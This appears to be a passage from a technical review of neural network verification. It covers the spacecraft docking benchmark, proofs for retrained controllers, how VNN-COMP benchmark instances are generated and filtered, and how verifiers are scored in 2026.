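ÿ = −2nẋ + F_y/m

The deputy's mass m is 12 kg, and the chief's orbital rate n is 0.001027 radians per second, or one orbit about every 102 minutes. In the original environment, each force ranges from −1 to 1 newton, so a thruster can change its velocity component by up to 0.083 m/s every second. The terms containing n contribute less than 0.001 m/s per second at the benchmark's starting states, so over 40 seconds the deputy moves almost as if only its thrusters acted on it.

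The controller reads the four states once per second and sets the two forces. It has two hidden layers of 256 neurons with the tanh activation, a smooth S-shaped function with values between −1 and 1. According to Sasaki and colleagues, its developers trained it with the original reinforcement learning procedure, except that its only inputs are position and velocity and a tanh replaces the hard cut-off on the forces.

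The safety rule is

√(ẋ² + ẏ²) ≤ 0.2 + 2n·√(x² + y²).

The deputy's speed limit is 0.51 m/s at 150 metres from the chief, 0.22 m/s at 10 metres and 0.2 m/s at the chief. Initially, x and y are each between 70 and 106 metres, and each velocity component is between −0.28 and 0.28 m/s. The deputy must stay within the speed limit for 40 seconds.

That is a small part of the mission. Even if the deputy flew straight at the chief at the speed limit, it would need about 340 seconds to reach it from the nearest starting position. The competition's property is therefore already intermediate, since it covers the beginning of the approach but not the docking.

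### Why the rule is hard to enclose

Most ARCH-COMP requirements compare the reachable set with a box. In the docking benchmark, the deputy's speed and the speed limit both depend on square roots, and the set of allowed states is not convex, so a point between two allowed states can be forbidden. For example, the deputy may fly at 0.4 m/s when it is 99 metres to the left or right of the chief, but not halfway between those positions. A tool therefore can't prove the rule by testing only the corners of its computed set.

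A simple alternative is to compare the highest speed in the set with the limit at the smallest distance. This check can fail even when the set obeys the rule. Suppose the true velocities at some step fill a disc of radius 0.35 m/s and the limit is 0.4 m/s. All are allowed, but the smallest upright box around the disc has corners at 0.49 m/s.

The square roots themselves are manageable. *Safe and Reliable Training of Learning-Based Aerospace Controllers* (Mandal, Amir and colleagues, 2024) studies the same craft and replaces each square root with the largest of a list of linear expressions, which amounts to replacing a circle with a polygon. With the paper's setting of 400 directions, the error is at most 0.003 per cent, but the query is longer because each square root needs 101 expressions.

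A more serious difficulty is the small margin between the starting speed and the speed limit. The fastest starting states have a speed of 0.396 m/s, and the limit at the nearest starting position is 0.403 m/s, which leaves 0.007 m/s. If the deputy starts there, flies towards the chief and never fires its thrusters, it exceeds the limit after about 11 seconds, because the limit falls faster than its speed. Less than 1 per cent of full thrust would prevent this, so the task is easy for a good controller. But the verifier has to prove that this particular network brakes enough. An error of 0.06 newtons in the bound on each force shifts each velocity component by 0.005 m/s in one second, which uses up nearly the whole margin.

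### Attempts up to September 2026

Docking entered ARCH-COMP in 2022, when the organisers expanded the suite from seven benchmarks to ten. Four tools took part that year, and their developers ran them on their own machines (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2022, *ARCH-COMP22 Category Report*). In 2023 the organisers kept the ten benchmarks and moved all tools to shared hardware. Two of the three tools verified more instances than in 2022 (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2023, *ARCH-COMP23 Category Report*).

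Three years later, in the 2026 report, Sasaki and colleagues write that docking remains unsolved "one more year". The report lists results for it only from CORA and JuliaReach. The table shows these attempts and the discrete-time test by Akinwande and colleagues, all of which used the full range of starting positions.

| Date and tool | Time | Starting velocity, each axis | Horizon | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
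| 2026, CORA | continuous | ±0.28 m/s | 40 s | unresolved after 95 s |
| 2026, JuliaReach | continuous | ±0.28 m/s | 40 s | unresolved |
| 2026, JuliaReach | continuous | ±0.14 m/s | 40 s | proved in 7 s |
| September 2026, CLIPPER, CORA, CROWN-Reach and immrax | discrete | ±0.28 m/s | 40 steps of 1 s | unresolved by all four |
| September 2026, OvertPoly and OVERTVerify | discrete | ±0.28 m/s | 40 steps of 1 s | not supported, because of the tanh neurons |

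Sasaki and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the nonlinear rule, the only one in the competition. The results suggest this is at most part of the explanation. CORA's reachable set exploded over time although the simulated runs looked stable, so the tool had failed to bound the motion itself tightly. JuliaReach proved the same nonlinear rule once the deputy started more slowly.

JuliaReach's smaller starting set has a quarter of the original volume, but the smallest starting margin rises by a factor of 28, from 0.007 to 0.205 m/s. Both velocity components are at most 0.14 m/s, so the speed is at most 0.198 m/s, which would be within the limit even right next to the chief.

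Splitting the original velocity range into four could show whether the size of the set or the margin made the difference. The velocities in JuliaReach's proof fill a square 0.28 m/s wide, and four squares of exactly that size cover the original range, one for each combination of signs. If JuliaReach could prove the property on all four, it would have proved the competition's property. If it failed on the squares, their size alone could not be the reason, and the small margin at their outer corners would be the likely cause.

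Varying the range of starting velocities also gives a natural series of properties, graded by difficulty. The property is proved for ±0.14 and unresolved for ±0.28. At about ±0.285 it is certainly false for every possible controller, because some starting states would already be over the limit. The competition uses only ±0.28, just below that point.

The discrete-time results are easier to compare with the competition's for docking than for the cart on a spring described earlier, where Euler steps changed the behaviour badly. In docking, one-second Euler steps misplace the deputy by at most about 2.4 metres after 40 seconds, even with constant full thrust on both axes, and this changes the speed limit by less than 0.005 m/s. That difference could matter where the margin is thinnest, but it is unlikely to explain why all four tools failed.

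### Proving that the craft eventually moves closer

In their 2024 study, Mandal and colleagues set the speed rule aside and asked whether the deputy makes progress. The obvious claim, that its distance to the chief keeps falling, is too strong because the craft may have to move away for a while. They used a weaker claim. For some number of steps k, either the distance or the speed has to be lower after k steps than at the start:

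|x_k| + |y_k| < |x_0| + |y_0| − ε, or
|ẋ_k| + |ẏ_k| < |ẋ_0| + |ẏ_0| − ε,

where ε is a small positive number. Adding absolute values, instead of taking square roots, makes both measures piecewise linear. If every state satisfies this claim, the deputy must eventually move closer. Otherwise its speed would have to fall by at least ε again and again, and it would end up below zero.

The team first tried a controller with the original design, two hidden layers of 256 neurons. This controller is similar but not identical to the competition's network. Verification took a long time, and in many regions the verifier, Marabou, found counterexamples for every k they tried. In one counterexample, the deputy starts almost at rest about 0.7 metres from the chief, moves steadily away and turns around only after many steps. This behaviour is awkward, but it doesn't show that the craft eventually fails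 to dock or breaks the speed limit.

Mandal and colleagues then changed the controller and its training to make verification easier:

- They started training runs within 5 metres of the chief instead of 150.
- They removed the speed and the speed limit from the network's inputs, leaving position and velocity.
- They rewarded reductions in |x| + |y|, to match the property they wanted to prove.
- They cut each hidden layer from 256 neurons to 20 and replaced tanh by ReLU.
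- They made the docking region smaller during training, so that the controller would perform better near the real one.

From the same starting state as in the counterexample, the new controller flies almost straight to the chief.

The proof covered all positions within 25 metres and velocities up to 0.2 m/s on each axis. The team divided the positions into 25 squares and split a region further whenever the verifier timed out, which produced 71 regions. In each region they increased k from 1 to at most 20, allowing about 1.4 hours per attempt. Marabou proved the claim in all 71. The largest k required was 12, the average was 5 and the median was 3.

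The running times varied much more than k did. The fastest region took 0.02 seconds and the slowest 4,296, with a median of 1.76 and a mean of 194. Regions near the chief were the hardest, and some of the distant ones needed no further splitting. A single instance covering all positions would have hidden these differences, and a timeout on it would not have shown that most of the space is easy.

Mandal and colleagues point out that the proof does not establish docking. A craft that swings back and forth past the chief could satisfy the claim forever, because its distance falls on the way in and its speed falls on the way out. They propose a further property, that a deputy that has begun to approach gets closer by at least ε within some number of steps, but leave its proof to future work. The argument also needs the claim to hold at every state the craft visits, so someone would have to show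 that the craft never leaves the region covered by the proof.

Some of the team's failed attempts show how much the form of a property matters. In polar coordinates, the distance to the chief is itself a state variable, so the progress claim is very simple. But the equations of motion become highly nonlinear, and the team couldn't approximate them well enough for a proof. They also tried dividing the state space into cells and drawing an arrow wherever the craft could get from one cell to another. The graph contained loops and routes out of the region, even with finer cells. Many of these routes were spurious because they joined movements that no single run could make in sequence.

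### Certifying docking and the speed rule together

The same group had more success with certificates. In *Formally Verifying Deep Reinforcement Learning Controllers with Lyapunov Barrier Certificates* (2024), Mandal, Amir and colleagues aimed to prove both that the craft docks and that it obeys the speed limit on the way.

Before building any certificates, they trained controllers of different sizes and simulated each one on 4,000 random starts, at rest and within 10 metres of the chief on each axis. These are the results they selected:

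| Neurons in each hidden layer | Runs without a safety violation | Runs that docked | Average steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 4 | 100% | 10% | 1,821 |
| 8, 8 | 11% | 100% | 389 |
| 16, 16 | 30% | 100% | 50 |
| 32, 32 | 5% | 100% | 59 |
| 64, 64 | 100% | 100% | 55 |
| 64, 64, 64, 64 | 100% | 99% | 58 |
| 200, 200 | 92% | 100% | 51 |

Every network except the smallest docked in almost every run, but several broke the safety rule in most runs. Larger networks were not reliably safer. The one with 200 neurons per layer broke the rule in about 320 of its 4,000 runs, while a network with 64 per layer never did. The smallest network was probably safe because it made little progress toward docking.

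The simplest way to prove the speed rule would be one-step induction: if the deputy obeys the rule now, it obeys it at the next step. For the car in the previous section, the equivalent claim was false for every controller. Here a controller could satisfy it, because at 0.4 m/s the limit falls by only 0.0008 m/s each second, and about 0.01 newtons of braking is enough to match that. But the network would have to brake correctly at every state on the limit, including states it never reaches, which a certificate can leave out.

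The certificate V is a second neural network, with two hidden layers of 30 neurons. The controller has two layers of 20. The verifier has to establish three things:

- V is at most 1 at every starting state.
- V is greater than 1 at every unsafe state.
- Whenever V is at most 1 and the craft has not docked, the next step lowers V by at least 0.0000001.

These conditions combine a barrier certificate with a Lyapunov function, so they imply that the craft never becomes unsafe and eventually docks. The guaranteed upper bound on docking time is extremely long. For example, if V never goes below −10, the proof guarantees docking within 110 million steps, whereas most of the simulated controllers needed fewer than 60.

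Whenever Marabou found a counterexample, the team added nearby states to the training data and retrained the certificate and the controller together. With this method alone, only one of 25 attempts succeeded within 12 hours, and it covered only starting positions within 1 metre on each axis. The team then fixed V by hand, at −10 in the docking region and 1.2 in the unsafe region, so that the network had to learn only the values in between. With this change, 12 of 25 attempts succeeded, but none covered starting positions beyond 3 metres.

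Chaining five controllers together extended the proof to 11 metres on each axis. The first controller docks from up to 3 metres away. The second starts from up to 5 metres away and only has to bring the craft into the states that the first controller's certificate covers. Each later controller builds on the previous one in the same way. The whole process took about 5.7 hours, counting only the fastest of five training attempts at each stage.

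The final result is stronger than the competition's property in that it includes docking and has no time limit. But the craft starts at rest within 11 metres, while the competition's deputy starts at least 70 metres away on each axis and may already be moving at almost 0.4 m/s. The starting sets do not overlap, so neither result would imply the other. At 2 metres per controller, the chain would need nearly 50 more controllers to reach 106 metres, and it would still have to handle craft that are already moving.

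### What the long failure measured

The failure on the competition's property could mean that the tools are too weak, that the controller is unusually hard to analyse, or that the property is false.

Simulations give some evidence that the full property is true. JuliaReach's developers report that their simulations indicate a correct controller, and the random sampling by Akinwande and colleagues found no violation in discrete time. But random sampling rarely finds the starts that matter most, because only about one start in 100,000 lies within 0.02 m/s of its speed limit. The obvious start to test is the nearest position with the highest speed towards the chief, x = y = 70 metres and ẋ = ẏ = −0.28 m/s. JuliaReach found its counterexamples for the double pendulum and the airplane by starting from the highest value of every state variable. In docking, that start is one of the safest, because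 the deputy is as far away as possible and moving outwards.

A violation could also occur later in the run. Training rewards the controller for getting closer and penalises it for speeding, which may teach it to fly just under the limit. In simulations of other docking controllers, a large network still broke the rule in 8 per cent of runs, which is another reason not to assume the property holds.

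If the property is true, the most likely obstacle is the size of the network combined with a small margin. The plant's equations are linear, so the plant is not the source of difficulty that it is in many other benchmarks. The network has 65,536 connections between its two hidden layers, compared with 4,096 between neighbouring layers of the quadrotor's controller, and errors in the bounds on one layer spread through all of them. The resulting errors in the force add up in the velocity. If nothing corrected them, a verifier would have to bound each force to within about 0.0016 newtons to keep the total below the starting margin of 0.007 m/s for 40 steps. For JuliaReach's slower starts, 0.044 newtons would be enough. Tools that track how the controller corrects the motion can tolerate larger errors, but the difference between these figures could plausibly explain why JuliaReach succeeded only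 with the slower starts.

The proofs so far are not evidence that verifiers have got better at the original problem:

| Proof | Controller | Starting states | Claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| JuliaReach, 2026 | the competition's | same positions, half the velocity range | speed rule for 40 s |
| k-induction, 2024 | retrained | within 25 m on each axis, moving at up to 0.2 m/s on each axis | eventually moves closer |
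| Certificates, 2024 | five new ones | at rest within 11 m on each axis | docks and obeys the speed rule |

JuliaReach's proof is the only one about the competition's network, and it depends on a weaker property. The k-induction study is the best evidence that a different controller helps, because the team tried the same approach before and after retraining. But they changed the network's size, activation function, inputs, reward and training distance all at once, so the comparison can't show which change mattered. In the certificate study, the controller and the proof were developed together, and the verifier's counterexamples shaped both.

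To measure progress in verifiers, the organisers would have to keep the network fixed and record the largest range of starting velocities each tool can handle. An improvement from ±0.14 to ±0.20 m/s would then count as progress, whereas under the present benchmark it is another failure. To measure the effect of the controller, they could train a second network for the same starts and speed rule, as the navigation benchmark does with its standard and robust controllers, and run the same tools on both. An engineer who only needs a safe spacecraft may reasonably choose the controller that is easier to verify, provided it still docks from the distances the mission requires.

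## Choosing instances that are neither too easy nor too hard

The docking benchmark has a single instance, and no tool has settled it. A designer can avoid this outcome by generating many instances and keeping the ones that separate the tools. According to Li and Nguyen, in *Destabilizing Neurons to Generate Challenging Neural Network Verification Benchmarks* (2025), VNN-COMP asks for benchmarks that at least one tool can partly solve but that not every tool can solve completely. A designer can look for such instances in four steps:

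1. Generate many candidates.
2. Run a cheap attack and remove the candidates for which it finds a counterexample.
3. Run a cheap proof method and remove the candidates it proves.
4. Run a strong verifier on the rest, sort them by how long it takes, and sample from each group.

Several of the best-documented examples are image-recognition tasks. They appear here only for their method, which works the same way for controllers.

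### Generating the candidates

The VNN-COMP benchmark TLL Verify Bench generates its properties at random. Its networks are synthetic, with two inputs between −2 and 2 and one output. Each property requires the output to be always above or always below a threshold c. The generator samples the network's outputs and picks c so that c is about equally likely to fall inside or outside the output range. It then picks "above" or "below" at random.

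If c is inside the range, the output is sometimes above c and sometimes below it, so the property is false either way. If c is outside, the property is true half the time. About three quarters of the properties should therefore be false. But in the 2026 results of Ladner and colleagues, the leading tools proved 20 of the 32 instances and found counterexamples for only 12. Chance would almost never produce such a gap, so either the networks in the competition were not typical or the thresholds did not follow the recipe. A designer should count the outcomes after generating instances, not rely on the intended proportions.

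Random thresholds also give little control over the margin between c and the outputs, and therefore over difficulty. SobolBox, a tool that estimates the output range from sampled points and so cannot prove that a property holds, gave the right answer on all 32 instances. This suggests that few thresholds were close to the limits of the true output range. A designer could instead place thresholds at fixed distances from the highest output that an attack can find, which would also produce a family of instances graded by difficulty.

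### Filtering by attack and by baseline

The α,β-CROWN developers used both filters for their ViT benchmark. It tests two small vision transformers, which classify an image by dividing it into patches and relating the patches to each other. The property to verify is that the classification stays the same when each pixel changes by up to 1/255 of its range.

The developers attacked each test image from 1,000 random starting points, with 100 gradient steps from each, and dropped the image if they found a counterexample. They also dropped images for which a basic form of bound propagation could prove the property. They then drew 100 of the remaining images at random for each network and set a 100-second time limit.

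This kind of attack needs a network that the designer can run and differentiate. For a closed-loop property, the attack takes longer because it has to search over starting states and simulate a whole run for each attempt. The designers of ml4acopf used a similar attack to tune their tolerances.

The attack filter lowers the share of violated instances. Suppose that 300 of 1,000 candidates are violated and the attack finds 95 per cent of these. Removing them leaves 715 instances, of which only 15, or about 2 per cent, are violated. A broken tool that always returned "proved" would then be right 98 per cent of the time.

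Something like this may have happened in 2026. ACT, a tool from the University of New South Wales, reported proofs for all 200 ViT instances. The next best tool, α,β-CROWN, proved 123, and no tool found a counterexample. Up to 77 of ACT's proofs are therefore unconfirmed by any other tool. They could be a real advance or errors, and ACT gave ten incorrect or unsupported answers on other benchmarks. The ViT benchmark's proposers had warned that it might not reveal unsound tools, because they had removed most of the violated instances.

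The proof filter needs a fast, sound method that supports every layer in the network, and it removes the candidates that method can prove. Tools built on the same method lose points they would have scored, while a tool with a different approach may lose fewer. The ViT filter may therefore have put α,β-CROWN at a disadvantage.

For another image benchmark, CIFAR100, the same team removed the instances that were easy to prove but kept some violated instances, about 18 per cent of the total, to help catch unsound tools. The filter worked as intended, since in 2026 the simple baseline SuperSimple proved none of the 200 instances and found 33 counterexamples, while the best tool settled 160.

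### Sorting by runtime

Konstantin Kaulen of RWTH Aachen University graded candidates by runtime for a 2026 image benchmark, Challenging Certified Training. Its six networks come from a training method meant to make robustness easier to prove. Kaulen ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 properties per network, for up to 1,000 seconds each. Of these 60,000 runs, 2,994 timed out. He then sampled from four runtime bands:

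| Time α,β-CROWN needed | Instances per network | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10 s | 2 | 12 |
| 10 to 100 s | 2 | 12 |
| 100 to 1,000 s | 3 | 18 |
| Unresolved after 1,000 s | 3 | 18 |

The unresolved properties make up 5 per cent of the candidates but 30 per cent of the benchmark, so a tool's score is not an estimate of how many robustness properties it can settle in general. Grading on this scale also takes a lot of computation. The timeouts alone add up to nearly 35 days of running time, while each tool has to finish the benchmark in six hours.

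The bands apply only to the setup that produced them. α,β-CROWN settled 42 of the 60 instances during grading but 38 in the competition, where the time limit averaged six minutes per instance. This was still the best result, and it leaves plenty of room for improvement.

Kaulen did not filter out easy violations. SuperSimple found 11 counterexamples, as many as any other tool, but proved nothing. Strong tools therefore differ from simple ones on this benchmark in what they can prove.

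### Making a solved instance harder

If grading leaves too few hard instances, a designer can make some from easy ones. ReluSplitter, a program introduced by Li and Nguyen, rewrites a network so that it computes the same function but is harder to verify.

It does this by turning stable neurons, which are always on or always off over the property's inputs, into unstable ones. The method in *Harnessing Neuron Stability to Improve DNN Verification* (2024) does the reverse and uses stable neurons to speed up verification. Suppose a neuron computes ReLU(z), and z always lies between 3 and 7. The neuron is always on, so its output is simply z. ReluSplitter picks a number between the two limits, such as 4.5, and replaces the neuron with three others:

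a = ReLU(z − 4.5)
b = ReLU(4.5 − z)
output = ReLU(a − b + 4.5)

If z is above 4.5, then b is zero and a is z − 4.5, so the output is z. If z is below 4.5, then a is zero and b is 4.5 − z, and the output is again z. But a and b are both unstable, so a verifier that bounds each of them between straight lines can now compute the output only to within about 0.94 of z in either direction, whereas before it could compute the output exactly in terms of z. To recover the exact value, it has to split the problem at z = 4.5.

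The harder version has the same answer as the original because the function is unchanged. If a verifier proved the original property, the harder version is also true, even if no tool can prove it directly. The designer then has an independent reason to believe that the property holds, which is usually missing for unresolved instances.

Li and Nguyen tested ReluSplitter on instances that verifiers could originally solve within one or two minutes. ReluSplitter also makes the networks larger, so Li and Nguyen built a control version of each rewritten network with the same number of extra neurons but no added instability. The table shows how much longer the ReluSplitter version took than the control, as a percentage of the original time. There were 156 instances for ACAS Xu and 41 for the image task of recognising handwritten digits.

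| Verifier | ACAS Xu, mean | ACAS Xu, median | Digits, mean | Digits, median | Digits, timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 6% | 2% | 1,154% | 2% | 3 |
| nnenum | 31% | 4% | 591% | 301% | 1 |
| NeuralSAT | 72% | 9% | 528% | 25% | 0 |
| Marabou | 159% | 32% | 582% | 73% | 13 |

All four verifiers could solve the original digit instances, so only the rewritten ones separate them. The added difficulty is very uneven. α,β-CROWN took at most 2 per cent longer on half the digit instances, but more than 100 times as long on a few. The rewriting barely slowed it down on the ACAS Xu networks, the only controllers in the experiment.

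There is also a risk that developers will tailor their tools to the trick. Because the neurons a and b are never on at the same time, a verifier could be programmed to detect such pairs and merge them again. This would improve its benchmark results without making it any better at verifying real controllers. In 2026, two tools settled all 120 instances of the VNN-COMP version, which includes both original and rewritten networks, while SuperSimple settled 52.

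### SuperSimple as a check on finished benchmarks

Kaulen also developed SuperSimple, the baseline that tries one attack and then bound propagation without splitting. Besides exposing benchmarks that have become too easy, it is meant to show what a non-expert could verify with modest computing power. Here are some of its 2026 results:

| Benchmark | Instances | Proofs | Counterexamples | Share settled | Best tool |
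|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 186 | 54 | 38 | 49.5% | 100% |
| LinearizeNN | 60 | 14 | 1 | 25.0% | 100% |
| cersyve | 12 | 0 | 6 | 50.0% | 100% |
| Malbeware (malware detection) | 150 | 120 | 29 | 99.3% | 100% |
| Challenging Certified Training (images) | 60 | 0 | 11 | 18.3% | 63.3% |

Malbeware is too easy, because SuperSimple settled all but one instance. LinearizeNN looks much harder and can separate better tools from the baseline, but it can't show which of the leading tools is best, because nine tools settled all 60 instances. A designer therefore has to look at the results of the strongest tools as well as the weakest.

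The cersyve result shows why it helps to count proofs and counterexamples separately. SuperSimple settled half of the instances, about the same share as on ACAS Xu, but it found all six violations and proved none of the six true properties. Of the other tools, three proved all six, two proved five, one proved three and one proved one. The violated instances are easy, but the true properties distinguish the tools well.

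A baseline is useful as a filter only if its answers are right. SuperSimple gave 14 incorrect or unsupported answers on SAT ReLU, a benchmark of logic puzzles encoded as neural networks. A designer who used SuperSimple to filter such a benchmark could discard good instances as already solved.

### Bias from the reference verifier

One verifier may need ten minutes for an instance that another solves in a second. If a designer keeps only instances that a reference verifier can solve, that verifier gets a perfect score by construction, and similar tools are likely to do well too. If the designer instead discards everything the reference verifier solves quickly, the same tools lose their easiest points.

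König (2025), in *Automated machine learning for neural network verification*, ran three leading GPU-based tools on 2,500 robustness properties of digit classifiers. At least one tool solved 2,308 of them, but all three solved only 948. A benchmark needs instances like the 1,360 that only one or two of the tools solved. A designer who had just one of these tools would call some of those instances solvable and others too hard, depending on the tool.

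α,β-CROWN was the reference verifier for Challenging Certified Training and also came first on it, settling 38 instances to the runner-up's 33. On CIFAR100, where the designers did not sort instances by runtime, the same two tools settled 160 and 158 of 200. The wider gap on Challenging Certified Training might reflect the grading, but that benchmark also has harder proofs, which could favour α,β-CROWN for legitimate reasons. These results are not enough to tell the two explanations apart.

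Runtimes also depend on the hardware and the tool's settings. A tool that runs on CPUs can work on one instance per core, as König points out, while a GPU-based tool generally uses the whole GPU for one instance. Which tool looks faster can therefore depend on whether the designer times one instance or a hundred. König ran every tool with its default settings, as a typical user would, whereas competition teams adapt theirs to the benchmarks. Kaulen also graded the instances with α,β-CROWN's standard configuration, so a tuned version might put them in different bands.

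For very small networks, runtime may be almost useless as a measure of difficulty. In *NN4SysBench* (2024), Lin, He and colleagues measured difficulty by the runtime of the verifier α,β-CROWN. One of their applications is a learned controller that decides how fast a computer sends data over the internet. Checking that it reacts sensibly to network conditions took an average of 2.97 seconds on the smallest version and 2.19 seconds on the largest, which has about seven times as many parameters. Much of that time was probably start-up. The number of subproblems a verifier has to solve would be a better measure here, although it is hard to compare between tools that split problems differently.

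### Reducing the bias

Using several reference verifiers helps if they work in different ways. Two tools that rely on bound propagation may fail on the same instances, so a designer might pair one of them with a tool based on mixed-integer programming. The designer should also publish each tool's version, settings, hardware and runtimes, so that others can check whether the results depend on the choice of verifiers.

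Keeping some violated instances in a benchmark can expose tools that report false proofs. Instances with easy counterexamples test this poorly, because many tools run an attack first and find the counterexample without reaching the code that produces proofs. *SoundnessBench* (2025) therefore uses counterexamples that are hard to find, and *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances* (2026) builds instances whose answers are known from the start.

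Publishing the generator lets organisers draw fresh instances each year. The idea goes back at least to 2020, when *Systematic Generation of Diverse Benchmarks for DNN Verification* (Xu, Shriver and colleagues) described a generator called GDVB. NN4SysBench comes with property templates, and users can choose the random seed and the number of properties. Fresh instances make it harder to tune a tool to particular cases, especially if teams have to fix their settings first, as *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that they did. Teams can still tune to the generator itself, but doing well on everything it produces at least requires a more general method than storing a fixed list of answers.

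### An invented example: a braking robot

The following benchmark and its results are invented. A small network controls the brakes of a warehouse robot. Its inputs are the distance d to the nearest obstacle, the robot's speed v and the weight of the robot's load, and its output is a braking rate. To stop in time at a constant rate, the robot has to brake at v²/(2d) or more.

Each instance covers a small box of states and requires enough braking for the worst state in the box. For distances from 2.0 to 2.2 metres and speeds from 1.0 to 1.1 metres per second, for example, the network must always brake at

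1.1² / (2 × 2.0) ≈ 0.30 m/s² or more.

The designer generates 1,000 such boxes at random and publishes the program and the seed. A gradient attack finds counterexamples in 180 boxes. The designer keeps 20 of these for the final benchmark and sets the rest aside. Bound propagation without splitting then proves 560 of the other 820, which leaves 260.

Next, the designer runs two reference verifiers on these 260 boxes for up to ten minutes each. Verifier A uses bound propagation with branch and bound, and verifier B uses mixed-integer programming.

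| | B settles it | B does not |
|---|---|---|
| **A settles it** | 150 | 40 |
| **A does not** | 30 | 40 |

The two verifiers are about equally strong: A settled 190 boxes and B settled 180. If the designer had kept only the boxes that A settled, A would score 100 per cent and B 79 per cent. With only the boxes that B settled, B would score 100 per cent and A 83 per cent.

To avoid this, the designer takes 20 boxes that both verifiers settle, 15 that only A settles, 15 that only B settles and 10 that neither does. Each group includes both short and long runtimes where possible. With the 20 easy violations, this makes 80 instances. The 10 that neither verifier settles may be true or false, so the designer attacks them again for longer and marks their answers as unknown. Rewriting some of the proved boxes with ReluSplitter could add hard instances whose answers are known.

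A and B now tie at 55 out of 80 because the designer chose the numbers that way. The benchmark can't be used to rank verifiers A and B, but it tests other tools more fairly than a set graded by A or B alone.

The final score also covers only the boxes kept in the benchmark, not all of the robot's possible situations. Verifier A settles 69 per cent of the benchmark, but if it also settles everything that the methods needing little compute do, it settles 930 of the original 1,000 boxes, or 93 per cent. An engineer who wants to know where the robot brakes hard enough needs the results for all 1,000, including the 180 or more boxes in which it sometimes fails to.

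## Scoring verifiers and checking their answers

In the braking-robot example, a verifier's score was the number of boxes it settled. A competition also needs a rule for wrong answers, because an engineer who believes a false proof may deploy a dangerous controller. Usually nobody knows the right answers in advance, so the organisers have to infer them from the tools' results.

### Points and scaling

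VNN-COMP 2026 gave a tool 10 points for each correct proof or counterexample, 0 for an unresolved instance and −150 for a wrong answer. A tool that finished within the time limit earned no extra points for speed.

The penalty discourages guessing. An answer that is right with probability p earns 10p − 150(1 − p) points on average. This is positive only if p is above 93.75 per cent, so a tool should answer only if its chance of being wrong is below 1 in 16.

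The organisers then scale each benchmark so that the best tool gets 100, with a negative total counting as zero, and add up the results. Without scaling, safeNLP, a text-classification benchmark with 1,080 of the main track's 3,373 instances, would supply almost a third of the available points. But scaling also means that a benchmark on which every tool does badly still hands out up to 100 points. Here is an invented competition with two benchmarks of 100 instances each:

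| Benchmark | A settles | B settles | A's score | B's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully solved | 100 | 90 | 100 | 90 |
| Mostly unsolved | 5 | 10 | 50 | 100 |
| Total | 105 | 100 | 150 | 190 |

B wins clearly even though it settled fewer instances, because an instance in the second benchmark is worth 10 points and one in the first is worth 1. Rewarding hard instances more is reasonable, but here the result depends on five instances, and a different random choice of instances could have reversed it. The value of an instance also varies widely between real benchmarks. Cersyve, the benchmark of safety certificates, has only 12 instances, so each is worth as much as 90 instances of safeNLP.

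Penalties lowered NeuralSAT's place in the 2026 ranking. According to Ladner and colleagues, this verifier from George Mason University gave 963 correct answers on safeNLP, which would have earned it a score of 89, but 86 penalties reduced that score to zero. Eight more penalties reduced its score on another benchmark to zero, and it finished fourth overall. It would have come third if it had left those 94 instances unresolved.

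A tool gets a penalty if it gives a false proof or if it reports a violation without supplying a valid counterexample. Agate, a new tool that finished last with 955 penalties, had a late bug that corrupted its counterexamples.

### Verdicts, times and set sizes

ARCH-COMP awards no points. Sasaki and colleagues write that the competition is meant to show what existing tools can do, not to rank them, and that the choice of benchmarks may favour some tools. For each tool, they report whether it verified or falsified the property and how long it took, and they include a plot of the reachable sets where possible. Teams can adapt their tools to the tasks. CORA's developers, for example, tuned its settings for every benchmark and wrote a separate algorithm for VerticalCAS.

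Two tools that reach the same verdict may differ a lot in precision. One way to measure precision is by the volume of the computed reachable set, or its area if there are two states. Suppose the true set at the end of a run is a square from −0.5 to 0.5 on both axes, and the property requires the first state to stay within ±1.

| Tool | First state | Second state | Area | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
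| A | ±0.6 | ±0.6 | 1.44 | proved |
| B | ±0.9 | ±0.9 | 3.24 | proved |
| C | ±1.1 | ±0.5 | 2.20 | inconclusive |

The true set has an area of 1. Tools A and B both prove the property, but A's set is 44 per cent too large and B's is more than three times the true size. A table of verdicts would not show the improvement if B's developers made its set as tight as A's. Tool C's set has a smaller area than B's, but C fails to prove the property because all its error lies in the direction that the property restricts. Volume is therefore useful alongside the verdict but can't replace it.

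Volume is also hard to interpret when there are many states. In a system with twelve states, making every side of a box 10 per cent too long triples the volume. Taking the twelfth root converts the volume back into an average side length, which is easier to interpret. CLIPPER's splits partway through a run, described earlier, made the final sets 1.4 to 1.7 times smaller in volume. For a system with four states, that would make the sides only 8 to 12 per cent shorter.

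Volume also has practical problems as a score. The exact volume of a curved set is hard to compute, and drawing a box around the set first would hide the advantage of using curved shapes. Sets can also have zero volume, as the initial set in the quadrotor benchmark does because six of its twelve states start at exactly zero. A bug that makes a tool miss reachable states would shrink its sets and improve its score, so the comparison should also check that simulated runs stay inside the computed sets.

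### The 2026 control results

Seven benchmarks in VNN-COMP 2026 concern controllers or their certificates. The table gives the results of the seven tools that did best overall or took part in the newer benchmarks. Each cell shows the number of proofs, then the number of violations. A dash means the report lists no result.

| Benchmark (instances) | α,β-CROWN | vibecheck | PyRAT | NeuralSAT | CORA | NNV | n2v |
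|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu (186) | 139 + 47 | 139 + 47 | 139 + 47 | 139 + 44 | 137 + 47 | 130 + 47 | 80 + 38 |
| Cersyve (12) | 6 + 6 | 6 + 6 | 5 + 6 | 6 + 6 | 5 + 6 | 1 + 4 | 0 + 6 |
| LinearizeNN (60) | 59 + 1 | 59 + 1 | 59 + 1 | 59 + 1 | 59 + 1 | 59 + 1 | 53 + 1 |
| LSNC-ReLU (80) | 68 + 12 | 68 + 12 | 0 + 8 | – | – | 0 + 9 | – |
| Isomorphic ACAS Xu (50) | 46 + 4 | 34 + 4 | 40 + 0 | – | 28 + 4 | – | – |
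| Monotonic ACAS Xu (50) | 0 + 50 | 0 + 50 | 0 + 50 | – | 0 + 47 | 0 + 50 | – |
| Adaptive cruise control (50) | 34 + 16 | 32 + 17 | 32 + 17 | – | – | 18 + 1 | 23 + 16 |

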